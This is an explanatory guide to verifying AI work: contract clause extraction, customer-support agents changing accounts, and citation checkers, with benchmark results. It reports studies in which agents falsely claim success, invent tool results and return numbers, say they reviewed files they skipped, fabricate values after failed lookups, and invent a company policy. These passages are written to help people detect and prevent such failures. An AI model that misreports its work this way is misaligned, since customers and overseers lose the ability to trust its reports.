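The reviewer reads the amendments in date order and notes when each takes effect and which words it changes. In the example, Amendment 1 only raises the price. From June 1, 2026, Amendment 2 replaces "90 days" in clause 12.2 with "60 days". An amended and restated agreement is different because it normally replaces the whole earlier text.

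It helps to record each version of a clause with its start and end dates. The software in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) stores clauses this way and picks the version that applies on a given date. It allows no gaps or overlaps between versions. For clause 12.2, the record would show 90 days until May 31, 2026, and 60 days after that.

The right version is sometimes an older one. For example, a dispute about a notice from 2025 would normally depend on the 90-day version. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested a similar problem with Thai statutes. When models had the current text instead of the text in force at the relevant time, they still cited the right sections, but their answers scored lower if an amendment had changed the rule. A correct clause number is therefore no evidence that the AI used the correct version.

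A model asked to merge the amendments into one clean copy can introduce new errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2025 study of statutes in which models produced an exact result for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A merged copy is easier to read, but the notice period should come from Amendment 2 itself.

A company's list of amendments can also mislead an AI checker if the list is wrong. Shah and colleagues took 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced and asked four models to review answers that cited the old ones. They gave the models the title, date and abstract of both documents. For 24 of the standards, they then added a record that wrongly listed the old document as in force. With that record, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from catching 23 of the 24 outdated citations to catching one, and Claude Opus 4.5 went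 from 17 to nine.

Changing the record to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did little to help. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete brought Gemini back to 22 and Claude to 17, but also brought back false alarms about documents still in force. Contract amendments may be harder, because they often change a single number and leave the rest of the document in force. A reviewer should check the list and also search the contract folder, email and the electronic signature system for amendments.

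### Exceptions and the deadline

A clause may have an exception in the same sentence or many pages away. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) found that exceptions that reverse a general rule are one reason software has trouble with contracts. The reviewer should search every document in the signed set for "12.2" and for words such as "notwithstanding", "subject to", "except" and "unless". For example, a schedule could require customers with a discount to give longer notice. The example has no such exception.

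The reviewer can now calculate the deadline in a spreadsheet by subtracting the notice period from March 1, 2027.

| Source of the notice period | Days | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 30 | January 30, 2027 |
| Signed agreement alone | 90 | December 1, 2026 |
| Signed agreement with Amendment 2 | 60 | December 31, 2026 |

A notice that arrived on January 30 would be 30 days late, and the company would have to pay for another year. If the company checked only the signed agreement, it might think on December 10 that it had missed its chance to leave, although it still had three weeks.

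The subtraction is correct only if the day of delivery counts towards the 60 days. If the contract or the governing law requires 60 full days between delivery and renewal, the last day is December 30. Clause 18 counts from arrival, so the courier also needs time to deliver before the New Year holiday. When the counting rule is unclear, the company should use the earliest date that any reasonable reading gives.

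A model can get the date arithmetic wrong even if it has the right notice period. A spreadsheet formula gives the same result every time, and a colleague can see which numbers went into it. The same applies to amounts, such as a late fee or a price increase tied to inflation.

### How well models extract clauses

Early tests used two collections from 2021. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts with more than 13,000 expert annotations on 41 subjects, such as governing law and renewal. Koreeda and Manning published 607 contracts with a list of statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination". A model has to decide whether the contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each statement.

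*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about 102 CUAD contracts. Each model received a whole contract and had to copy the relevant sentences or reply that there were none. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, with 0.644 out of a possible 1. It reached about 0.9 on easy subjects such as governing law, but scored near zero on the notice period for stopping a renewal. Gemma 3 12B, the only other model compared by subject, also scored near zero on the notice period.

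The models may have read some notice periods correctly and still been scored as wrong, because an answer counted only if it covered the entire passage that the annotators had marked. Copying half of a long clause was a miss. Some of the annotations may also be wrong. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, left CUAD out partly because its annotations seemed to need revision.

Newer models did much better on this term in a test by Onit, a legal software company. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared Onit's own model, Olava Extract, with five others on 24 contracts in which lawyers had labeled 508 items in 26 categories. Precision and recall in the table cover all 26 categories.

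| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, renewal notice period | F1, termination notice window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.812 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.750 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 1.000 | 0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.693 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.765 |

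The perfect scores for renewal notice don't establish that a model can reliably report the notice period. Lincoln and colleagues counted a duration as correct if the answer contained the right text or if the quoted passage overlapped the one the lawyers had marked. A model could therefore quote the right clause, give the wrong number of days and still pass. Renewal notice periods also appeared in about a quarter of the contracts used to develop Olava. At that rate, only about six of the 24 test contracts would have had one.

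Precision gives a rough idea of how often models report terms that are not in the contract. About 31% of the items GPT-5.4 extracted matched no label, compared with 19% for Olava. Some of these were probably invented, but others may have been correct values in a different format, because the researchers did not convert dates or amounts to a common form.

The evidence on long contracts is mixed. Liu and colleagues report lower accuracy on longer clauses, while Arbel and Hoffman found no link between accuracy and contract length. In both studies, the researchers gave the models the full document, except for any clause they had hidden, so the results do not cover systems that rely on retrieval.

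Lincoln and colleagues left amendments, order forms and schedules for future work, so their results don't measure how often a model finds the current term when a contract spans several documents. Neither extraction study followed companies that relied on a wrong clause, so the scores don't measure how much such a mistake costs.

### Claims that a clause is missing

An AI summary may include the claim that a contract has no liability cap, meaning no limit on what one party can owe the other. The reviewer can't check this against a single clause and has to search all the signed documents, because a cap on any page they miss would make the claim false.

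*ContractEval* (Liu et al.) measured how often models replied "no related clause" when the contract had one. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

If most contracts have a clause, a model that rarely misses it can still be unreliable when it reports that the clause is absent. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 contracts have a liability cap, and a model misses 7% of the caps but always recognizes a contract without one. It would report "no cap" for the 20 contracts that have none and for five or six that do, so more than one in five of these reports would be false.

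To check a claim that a contract has no liability cap, the reviewer first makes sure that every file is searchable, because a search can't find words on a scanned page without a text layer. The reviewer then searches each document, including order forms and amendments, for "liability", "aggregate", "exceed", "maximum" and "limited to". A cap can avoid all of these words, for instance by making a refund of one year's fees the customer's only remedy, so the reviewer also has to read the clauses on warranties, indemnities, remedies and insurance in full. If a schedule is missing, the claim stays undecided.

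AI can help if the request is specific. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models were poor at noticing what a clinical note had left out. They did better when software listed the facts from the consultation and checked whether each was in the note. A similar approach for contracts would be to ask the model, one document at a time, to quote every sentence that limits what a party must pay. This is untested on contracts, and the reviewer still has to read the clauses.

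An AI can also draw the wrong conclusion when a contract doesn't address an issue. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on 58 scenarios and ten coverage contracts. The most common type of error was concluding that a contract denied coverage when it had no clause about the scenario. Similarly, a contract without a liability cap does not necessarily create unlimited liability, because the governing law may set limits.

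### Extraction errors and errors of interpretation

Comparing the AI's answer with the signed contract will show whether it copied the wrong number of days. But finding a quotation in the contract shows only that the quotation is real, not that the AI drew the right conclusion from it. Wu and Xiao found that adding definitions changed scores for extracting CUAD clauses by at most 0.3 points, but raised accuracy by about five points on their questions about what the defined terms covered. A model can therefore do well on extraction and still apply the clause wrongly.

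A model's accuracy on questions about what a clause means can vary a good deal within one kind of contract. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on statements about nondisclosure agreements. The model was always right on several statements but only 53% and 55% accurate on two others, which had six and five test items respectively. For some items, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

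In Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), LegalOn reports that general-purpose models in its tests often found the right topic but missed the legal standard. LegalOn sells contract-review software, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits the independent studies.

If the customer's parent company sends the notice under the maintenance contract, everyone may agree on the words of clause 12.2 and still disagree about whether the notice counts as coming from a party. The answer depends on the governing law and perhaps on how the companies have dealt with each other before, so a lawyer has to decide. If there is no time for that, the customer can avoid the question by sending its own signed notice by courier well before December 30.

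## Checking a customer record before acting on it

A customer's account, unlike a court opinion, can change while an agent is working on it, because the customer, a colleague or another program may be using it too.

### Wrong accounts, unchecked claims and old data

Many customers share a name. When a search does not show that there are other matches, agents usually act on the first one, as they did with the two reservations for Sophia Silva.

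Customers mix up order numbers, forget earlier refunds and occasionally lie. A colleague's note or another agent's message can also be wrong, since it records only what the writer believed at the time. Even a balance the agent looked up itself at the start of a long chat may be out of date by the end.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures agents' mistakes in a simulated online shop and airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a fictional database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the required facts.

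GPT-4o, the best model in those tests, failed 40 of the 115 retail tasks in one round. Four of these failures came from flaws in the tasks. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. It made a wrong decision in 25% and only partly completed the request in 19%.

GPT-4o made an average of 0.46 tool calls per task with a customer, product, order or item number that did not exist, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made 2.08. Such calls usually do little harm, because the database returns an error. A real number that belongs to another customer is more dangerous, because the call may succeed.

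### Lookups that return nothing usable

An agent that looks up an order's earlier refunds may get an empty result because the search failed or used the wrong order number. If the agent takes this to mean there were no refunds, it may refund the customer twice.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when a lookup fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for facts from fictional company records, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. The table shows how often the model then gave a false answer, which could be an invented value, an unusable value repeated as real, or a made-up reason for not answering.

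| What the tool returned | Status | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The model correctly reported every failure that came with an error status. It gave false answers only when the status was "ok" and it had to detect the problem itself. Developers could therefore have the tool return an error whenever the value is missing or unreadable. Sethi and colleagues expect this to help but leave it for future work.

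In one test, new instructions required the model to write a line before answering that reported whether the lookup was "OK" or "FAILED". False answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% across 688 questions. A program can read that line and stop the agent from acting on a failed lookup. Every lookup in the test had failed, so the result does not show how often the new instructions would make a model reject a good value.

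Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are software kits that include standard instructions for the model. Sethi and colleagues examined nine frameworks and found that none of the standard instructions covered what to do when a tool fails.

### Invented company policies

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users who asked for help got an email from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy did not exist. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

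Some users reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Because of the invented policy, customers could mistake a possible fault for a deliberate rule, which gave them a reason to stop reporting it.

A company may also have to pay for what its bot tells customers, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its message linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

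Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also found that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply to one that did.

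Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Based on the fares, charges and taxes in his decision, the damages should have been C$670.88, but two of his sums are each C$10 off. People make arithmetic mistakes too, so a program should calculate refunds no matter who approves them.

A support agent should answer a policy question only from the company's current written policy, with the relevant sentence in view. If a customer asks about logouts and the agent finds no rule about them, it should say so and report a possible fault. The agent also has to check the policy's date, because an old copy is as unreliable as an old account balance.

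### Reports of actions that did not happen

An agent can report that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool, or after the call has failed. The customer then stops asking, and the missing refund may go unnoticed for weeks.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false claims of success in 9,876 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 1,730 conversations in which the agent failed its task, 616 ended with the agent claiming it had succeeded. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed conversations, and about one in ten of all conversations, ended with such a claim.

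The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before replying. It often reasoned that the action must have worked instead of checking the database. Advani identified false claims by searching the agents' last messages for phrases such as "successfully". A manual check of 200 conversations matched the results of this method in 91.5% of cases.

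In telecom tasks, only 3% of failed conversations ended with a false claim. The customer in those tasks also has tools, for example to check a phone's settings, and can see whether a fix worked. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but one type of task with 15 false claims is too little evidence to rule out other explanations for the low rate.

Newer models still make false claims. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent using GLM 5.3 FlashX that was supposed to return an Amazon purchase. The login and tool calls failed, but the agent invented tool results and return numbers and reported success.

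Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% they did not mention the gap. Reviewing files differs from serving customers, but a customer who reads only the agent's last message may likewise not know that it skipped a record.

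### Changing an account

A safe change to an account takes seven steps:

1. **Match a unique identifier and a second one.** Names are not unique, and one mistyped digit can turn an account number into someone else's. If 40,000 of 100,000 possible numbers are in use, a random wrong number leads to a real account 40% of the time. A second identifier, such as an order number or email address, exposes the mistake.
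2. **Read the live record.** The agent should read it just before the change, even if it read the same record earlier in the conversation.
3. **Check authority and written policy.** The person asking must have the right to change this account, the policy must allow the change, and the agent must have permission to make it.
4. **Show the exact change.** The customer should see the account, the amount and where the money will go, then answer yes or no.
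5. **Write only if the record is unchanged.** Many databases give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The agent sends the version it read, and the database rejects the change if the current number is different.
6. **Attach a key that prevents a repeat.** The key is a unique code for one approved change. If the same key arrives twice, the system returns the first result and does not make the change again. Programmers call this an idempotency key.
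7. **Read the record back.** The agent reports success only after finding the new entry in the database.

Matching the identifiers finds the right account but doesn't prove that the person in the chat owns it. The retail policy in τ-bench accepts an email address, or a name and zip code, as proof of identity, but neighbors and relatives may know these too. For a payment or a change of address, a login or a code sent to the email address on file is better evidence of ownership.

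*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that checked out the same $15.50 order twice, an error that the last two steps are meant to prevent or reveal. The agent's reply was acceptable, and it had called the right tools in the right order. Only a comparison with the database showed that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### Which checks belong in code

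A model may overlook an instruction, but a program can apply a fixed rule to every tool call. τ-bench enforces some rules in its tools and leaves others to the agent. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the airline's cancellation tool does not check whether the rules allow a passenger to cancel, and the policy states that the agent must check this itself.

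The shop's exchange tool cannot check whether an order belongs to the customer in the chat, because the agent does not have to supply that customer's ID. Only a sentence in the policy forbids the agent from helping one customer with another's order. The tool does reject orders that the customer has not yet received, items that are out of stock and gift cards with too little money. It also changes the order's status after an exchange, so a second exchange of the same order fails.

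A program could close this gap by storing the account number once the customer has proved their identity, then rejecting any call that concerns another account. The table shows the same division for the rest of the work.

| Task | Model | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the account | Asks for missing details | Returns the number of matches and restricts the conversation to one account |
| Apply the policy | Finds the relevant rule and explains it | Enforces amounts, deadlines and the agent's spending limit |
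| Get confirmation | Answers questions about the change | Displays the values from the pending call and records the yes |
| Make the change | Requests it | Checks the version and attaches the key |
| Report the result | Explains it to the customer | Reads the record and blocks a claim of success if the entry is missing |

The program has to create the key when the customer approves the change. If the model created a new key for each attempt, the payment system would treat a retry as a new refund. The program should also build the confirmation from the values in the pending call, because a summary written by the model could show $180 while the call contains $240.

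Written instructions still matter. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. But even 33.2% is far too low for instructions to be the only safeguard. Moving checks into the surrounding program can also let an agent complete more of its authorized work, as the tests of written safety policies showed.

Code applies a rule even when the rule is wrong, so a wrong refund limit affects every customer until someone notices it. Some policies also leave room for judgment, such as those on goodwill payments, and the program should send those cases to a person.

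### A refund of $240

Daniel Reyes writes to an online shop that he has returned a coffee machine and wants his $240 back. A search for his name finds two accounts, 51620 and 58834, so the agent asks for his order number and sends a code to the email address he gives. Both the order and the email address belong to account 51620, and Reyes enters the correct code.

The live record shows a payment of $240 and a refund of $60 from May, when the delivery was late. The order is at version 12, and the warehouse has logged the return. The shop can still refund at most $240 − $60 = $180. Reyes may have forgotten the earlier refund or may think it was separate compensation, so the agent should mention it.

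The shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and Reyes is within that period. The agent may refund up to $200 without a supervisor. The most Reyes could get back is $180, and if the policy deducted a $15 return fee, the refund would be $165.

The program shows Reyes the pending refund of $180 for order 7719, to the card he used for the purchase. He agrees. The refund call contains the account, the order, the amount, version 12 and a new key.

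Suppose a colleague had refunded another $30 while Reyes was reading the message. The order would be at version 13, so the database would reject the call. The agent would read the order again, find that only $150 was left to refund and ask Reyes to confirm the new amount. Without the version check, the shop would pay out $270 on a $240 order.

If the call times out, the agent won't know whether the refund went through, so it should send the same call again with the same key. The system has to look up the key before it compares versions, because if the first call succeeded, the order is already at version 13, and a version check would reject the retry without showing that the refund exists.

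A limit on the total refund would also stop a second payment of $180, because nothing would remain to refund. But if the agent had approved $50 and sent it twice with different keys, both payments would fit under the limit and Reyes would receive $100.

Finally, the agent reads the order again. It finds one new refund of $180 with the status "pending" and a refund total of $240. It can tell Reyes that the shop has submitted the refund and when the money should arrive, but it should not say that the money is already on his card.

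### Success once and success every time

In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. An average like this does not show whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

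pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) counts the choices in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The overall test score is the average over all tasks.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks, meaning its average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If its chance of success were 61.2% on each task, pass^8 would be about 2%. The agent must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and much less so on others, and a company would want to know which tasks it handles reliably.

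These scores are now mainly a baseline. According to *SEATauBench* (2026), researchers have since corrected many of the tasks and added new ones, including banking and voice calls in τ³-bench. But *J-tau* (2026) reports that the τ-bench series still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one correct result, and that the series' method of combining scores overestimates some models. Small differences in these scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

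Banerjee and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested 16 current systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business. A system succeeds at a task only if it passes every check that applies, such as using the right tools, giving the right reply and leaving other records alone. Success rates ranged from 64.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Customer support was the hardest area, where the systems averaged 56.4% and the best, Muse Glimmer 30B, reached 68.0%. These rates do not measure harm to customers, because an agent also fails if it politely gives up or skips a required step. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but met every requirement in only 66.8%.

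For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated the success rate they would have gotten by grading only the agent's reply. It was 10.5 to 11 percentage points too high. A company that judges its support agent by reading chats would overestimate how often the agent succeeds for the same reason.

When the researchers ran every task three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 85.5% of attempts but completed only 78.2% of the tasks all three times. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have completed about 63% of them all three times, so many of its failures were on the same tasks. A company can send requests like those to a person. The other failures are harder to plan for, since the agent handled the same request correctly on another run.

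In τ-bench, an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm and still get full marks, because the final database is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results corrupt successes. Advani cites its finding that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench violated procedure. An agent that skips identification and happens to choose the right customer passes the test, but if it keeps skipping that step, it will eventually expose someone's account.

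A company should test its own agent several times on each kind of request, using a copy of its own database. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing and reporting each measure separately, including rule violations and how well the agent recovers from errors. A combined score could hide a few payments to the wrong account if most answers were correct.

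Detecting rare errors takes many test runs. If an agent makes no wrong payments in 300 independent test refunds, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company that issues 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong payments a month.

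## Using software or a second model as the checker

The longest appeal brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. One person would need about two working weeks to check them at five minutes each. Software can do part of this work, but every checker misses some errors and flags some correct items.

| Checker | Evidence behind its verdict | Usual weakness |
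|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and database lookups | A stored record, compared field by field | Gaps in the database, and no judgment of meaning |
| The same model asked again | What the model learned in training | No new evidence |
| A different model | What another model learned, often from the same text | Shared errors |
| An agent with search tools | Whatever its searches return | Mistaking an empty search for proof |

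### Detection and false alarms

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared checkers on 2,526 references in the style of machine-learning papers, 1,036 real and 1,490 false. They made most of the false ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word of the title ("Attention Is All You Need" became "Attention Is All You Want"). They had GPT-5.1 invent others and took 108 from documented incidents. The test covers only whether a paper exists and whether its details are right, so it doesn't show whether a checker can tell what a paper supports.

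The table shows results for the 1,119 references in the main public set.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 as an agent searching Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | 96.7% | 47.8% |

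A high detection rate means little if the checker also flags many real references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught slightly more false references than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also flagged 70% of the real ones. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, flagged 97.5% of the false references and 94.0% of the real ones. Larger versions with up to 32 billion parameters did no better.

The DOI lookup missed most false references because many of them have a working DOI or none. The models had the most trouble with slightly altered titles (the median model caught 67%) and real titles under the wrong authors (52%). A program that retrieves the record can catch both if it compares every field. Kim and colleagues tested their rule-based program, bibtex-updater, on 341 references that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews. It caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works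 with wrong authors, because it accepted a matching title without checking the authors again.

### Errors that models share

Phalod's tests showed that asking a model to check its own work helps with some reasoning errors, but much less when the model never learned the relevant fact. HALLMARK includes a similar test, because GPT-5.1 wrote most of the 90 references in the public set that came from a language model. As a checker, GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of these, compared with 84.6% of the references that the researchers had altered by fixed rules.

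Other models had the same difficulty, so the problem isn't limited to a model checking its own inventions. Qwen3-235B caught 73.0% of the model-written references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 72.2%, and its drop from the rule-altered references was even larger than GPT-5.1's. A reference that a language model invents fits the usual pattern of a real one, so any model that judges by pattern is likely to accept it. Switching to a different model therefore helps a little, but looking the reference up helps much more.

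Kim and colleagues also counted how often two models made the same mistake. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the same 30 of the 606 false references in the public set, compared with about 8 if their errors had been unrelated. They also wrongly flagged the same 244 of the 513 real references, compared with about 192 if their errors had been unrelated.

Two models can make the same mistakes, and shared training text is one likely reason. Both may flag a real but little-known paper because it rarely appears in that text, and both may accept a plausible invented one. Models also differ in how readily they flag items, and those with similar flagging rates agree more. Two models that flag readily will therefore often confirm each other's false alarms.

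New papers cause the same problem, because a model cannot have learned about work that appeared after its training ended. In a separate test with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of these papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 12.0%, but both have later training data and may have been trained on these papers. When Kim and colleagues reminded models of their training cutoff, false alarms fell, but mostly because the models then gave no verdict.

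### Why agents flag papers that exist

The GPT-5.1 agent wrongly flagged a higher share of real references than GPT-5.1 alone, even though access to databases should solve the problem of unfamiliar papers. Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a search tool caught 99.0% of false references but also flagged 43.1% of real ones, about 2.7 times the share it flagged without the tool.

Kim and colleagues found that the agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. No single database holds every paper, so the more databases an agent searches, the more likely at least one is missing a real paper. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title, and they applied three rules to the same results.

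| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

A simple calculation gives similar false positive rates. Suppose each of the three databases finds 65% of real papers, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one misses a given real paper is about 73% (1 − 0.65³), and the chance that all three miss it is about 4% (0.35³).

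The strictest rule has a low detection rate because it checks only for missing titles, so a real title with the wrong authors or conference passes. A checker therefore needs to flag a reference either when every suitable database lacks the work or when a record it has found contradicts the reference. If only one database lacks the work, the verdict should be "undecided".

A checker must also distinguish a search that failed from one that ran and found nothing. During the study, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and in early 2026 OpenAlex stopped accepting searches without a key.

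Agents don't always flag too many real references. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 47.0% of the real references in the main set but only 4.5% of those in the set of ChatGPT references. The real references in the ChatGPT set were journal articles that databases cover well, so the agent rarely had to interpret a partial match.

### Lookup first, then a model

In a cascade, a cheap check settles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive checker. Kim and colleagues first ran bibtex-updater, which settled 882 of the 1,119 references, then used a language model with search tools to examine the other 237. References that neither stage could settle counted as flagged. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones, the best result in the study.

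The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the list of error types in the test. The program's checks partly match those error types, so it might do worse on unanticipated errors. On a second set of 831 references, the detection rate was the same, but the false positive rate was 5.8%. That set has the same error types, so the program still had this advantage.

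The language model also contributed less than the result suggests. Of the 237 references that reached it, Sonnet flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided, which were counted as flagged. Flagging all 237 without a language model would have given almost the same rates. When GPT-5.1 was the second stage, it cleared 11 references, and the published rates imply that at least ten of them were false. This cascade mainly shows that a good lookup program is useful on references that suit it.

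### What a flag means when few references are false

Nearly six in ten references in HALLMARK are false. In real papers the share is far lower, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let p be the share of references that are false, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The precision, meaning the share of flags that are real errors, is

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If 2% of references are false, precision for Claude Opus 4.7 (d = 0.906, f = 0.154) is 0.0181 / (0.0181 + 0.1509), or about 11%. For the cascade (d = 0.99, f = 0.037), it is about 35%. The table shows each checker's expected results for 1,000 references, 20 of them false.

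| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 agent with three databases | 19.3 | 468 | 4% |
| Cascade, main set | 19.8 | 36 | 35% |
| Cascade, second set | 19.8 | 57 | 26% |

False alarms outnumber real errors in every row because there are 49 genuine references for each false one. The ratio of d to f determines the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro has higher precision than Opus because its false positive rate is a third as high, although it misses more than half of the false references.

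If a reviewer needs ten minutes to settle a flag, the 169 flags from Opus take about 28 hours, and 25 of those hours go to references with nothing wrong. The cascade's 56 flags take a little over nine hours. Kim and colleagues estimate that running Opus on 1,000 references costs about $5, so a slightly more expensive checker with fewer false alarms would easily save more in reviewers' time than it added in running costs.

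About two of the 831 references that Opus does not flag would be false, a rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. That may be low enough for a first look at a reading list, but not for a court filing.

Running a second checker on the flagged references helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the second checker had the same rates as Opus and unrelated errors, a flag from both would be right about 41% of the time instead of 11%. Another language model would probably help less, because two models often fail to recognize the same papers.

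#### People wrongly accused

A flag on a published or submitted paper implies that a named person cited something that doesn't exist. If errors are independent, Opus would flag at least one reference in 99.9% of papers whose 40 references are all real, and the cascade would do so in 78%. A journal that treated any flag as misconduct would accuse most careful authors. Authors who cite very recent or little-known work would get the most flags.

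ICLR, a machine-learning conference, used an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without further review and reported a significant rate of false alarms. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag only as a reason for a person to check the reference.

People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. If a citation to a real paper gives the wrong conference name, that may be the author's own mistake. When Kim and colleagues treated flags on citations to real works with wrong details as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranked above the cascade. A conference should decide which errors it wants to punish before it chooses a checker.

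#### Different shares of false references

The 2% figure is an assumption and may be too high for published papers. The company GPTZero found hallucinated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. The share of individual references that are hallucinated must be much smaller. If it were 0.5%, a flag from Opus would be right only 2.9% of the time.

The share of flags that are real errors is much higher when an author checks a fresh AI draft. The lowest rate of fabricated references reported in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* was 11.4%. At that rate, 43% of Opus's flags and 77% of the cascade's would be real errors. A checker that is a burden to a conference can therefore still be useful to an author before submission.

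### Agents that check court citations

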